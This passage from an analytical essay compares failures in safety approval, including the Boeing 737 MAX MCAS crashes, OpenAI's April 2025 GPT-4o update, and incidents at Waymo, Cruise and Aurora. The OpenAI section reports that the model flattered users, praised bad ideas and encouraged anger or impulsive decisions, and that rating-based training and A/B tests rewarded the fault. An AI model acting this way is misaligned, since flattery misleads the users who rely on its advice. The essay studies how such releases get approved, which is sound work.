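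In October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack reading set off MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down software, on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Nineteen weeks after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Most other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

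The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots must train for it in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that move the flight controls without the pilots' command. Beyond the MCAS fixes, the technical panel wanted regulators to assess how each change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew, because reviewing components separately can miss how they interact.

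### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and could encourage anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company approved the release.

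OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful in testing, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It then tested the candidate with automated tests, safety evaluations and hands-on checks by experts. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares the results of giving different versions to different users. Most of the test results looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

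Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't specifically identified flattery. Although OpenAI staff had discussed that risk, none of the tests used to approve releases measured it. Managers had to choose between good numbers and the testers' vague unease. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The good numbers were misleading as well as incomplete. People tend to like flattery, so a test that measures whether they like a model can reward the fault it should catch. A bigger A/B test would probably have made managers more confident in the wrong decision. The company would have needed a different measurement, such as how often the model agreed with users who were clearly mistaken.

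OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Rolling back software is much easier for a chatbot than for a plane, but the rollback didn't undo the advice people had already received. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, so if the update had led one in 10,000 of them to make a bad decision, that would have been 50,000 people.

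Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to stop it. Testers' impressions can now block a launch even when A/B results look good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier and to add tests for flattery.

These rules give testers' unease more weight, but OpenAI didn't specify how many testers must object or who decides whether an objection is serious enough. Giving every tester a veto would block many good releases. It might be better for a single objection to delay the release for a day while someone works out what the tester has noticed and designs a test for it.

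### What the failures have in common

| Case | Information the decision lacked | Doubts or objections |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Other causes of the violations, including remote workers' errors | The school district asked for a pause, and Waymo refused |
| Cruise | The DMV didn't at first know that the car had dragged the woman | Many employees knew, but the company didn't make it clear to officials |
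| Aurora | The public doesn't know which parts worried PACCAR | Aurora disagreed with PACCAR but gave way |
| Boeing | Key FAA staff didn't know how powerful MCAS had become | Boeing kept the single sensor despite an engineer's question |
| OpenAI | No release test measured flattery | Managers preferred good test results to testers' unease |

More signatures wouldn't have improved most of these decisions, because the extra approvers would have relied on the same information. Another FAA engineer who read Boeing's original description of MCAS would probably have approved it too, and another manager at OpenAI would have seen the same encouraging A/B results. At Boeing, an effective remedy would have been a rule that any increase in what MCAS could do cancelled the earlier approvals and required Boeing to send the new figures to everyone who had signed.

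Responsibility was diluted in different ways. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, and each could assume that a colleague would explain it to the regulators. At the FAA, one group had the knowledge and another made the decisions. Waymo's software referred a decision about a school bus to a remote worker, who seems to have got it wrong. OpenAI's case fits this pattern least well, because the decision-makers had heard the testers' concerns and chose to go ahead. OpenAI needed a better way to weigh those concerns.

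In four of the cases, the evidence did not cover the situation that mattered. Boeing relied on an analysis of a weaker version of the function, and OpenAI measured whether people liked the model but not whether it flattered them. Waymo's fix addressed only one reason its cars passed buses. Cruise's cars had driven too few miles to show what they would do with someone underneath. Aurora might be a fifth case if PACCAR knew of a weakness that the safety case had missed, but the public explanation has too little detail to tell.

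Failures get reported far more often than good refusals or false alarms, so these cases don't show that doubters are usually right. Suppose testers object to 20 of a company's 100 releases, and three of those 20 are harmful. If managers overrule every objection, the public may hear about the three releases that went wrong and nothing about the other 17. Stopping all 20 would be worthwhile only if letting a harmful release through were more than about six times as bad as refusing a beneficial one. Stopping them all may be an easy decision for a plane but not for a small change to a chatbot's tone.

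Even PACCAR's objection became public only because Aurora had already advertised its driverless launch and had to explain why someone was back in the driver's seat. If PACCAR had objected a month earlier, Aurora might have launched later without giving a reason.
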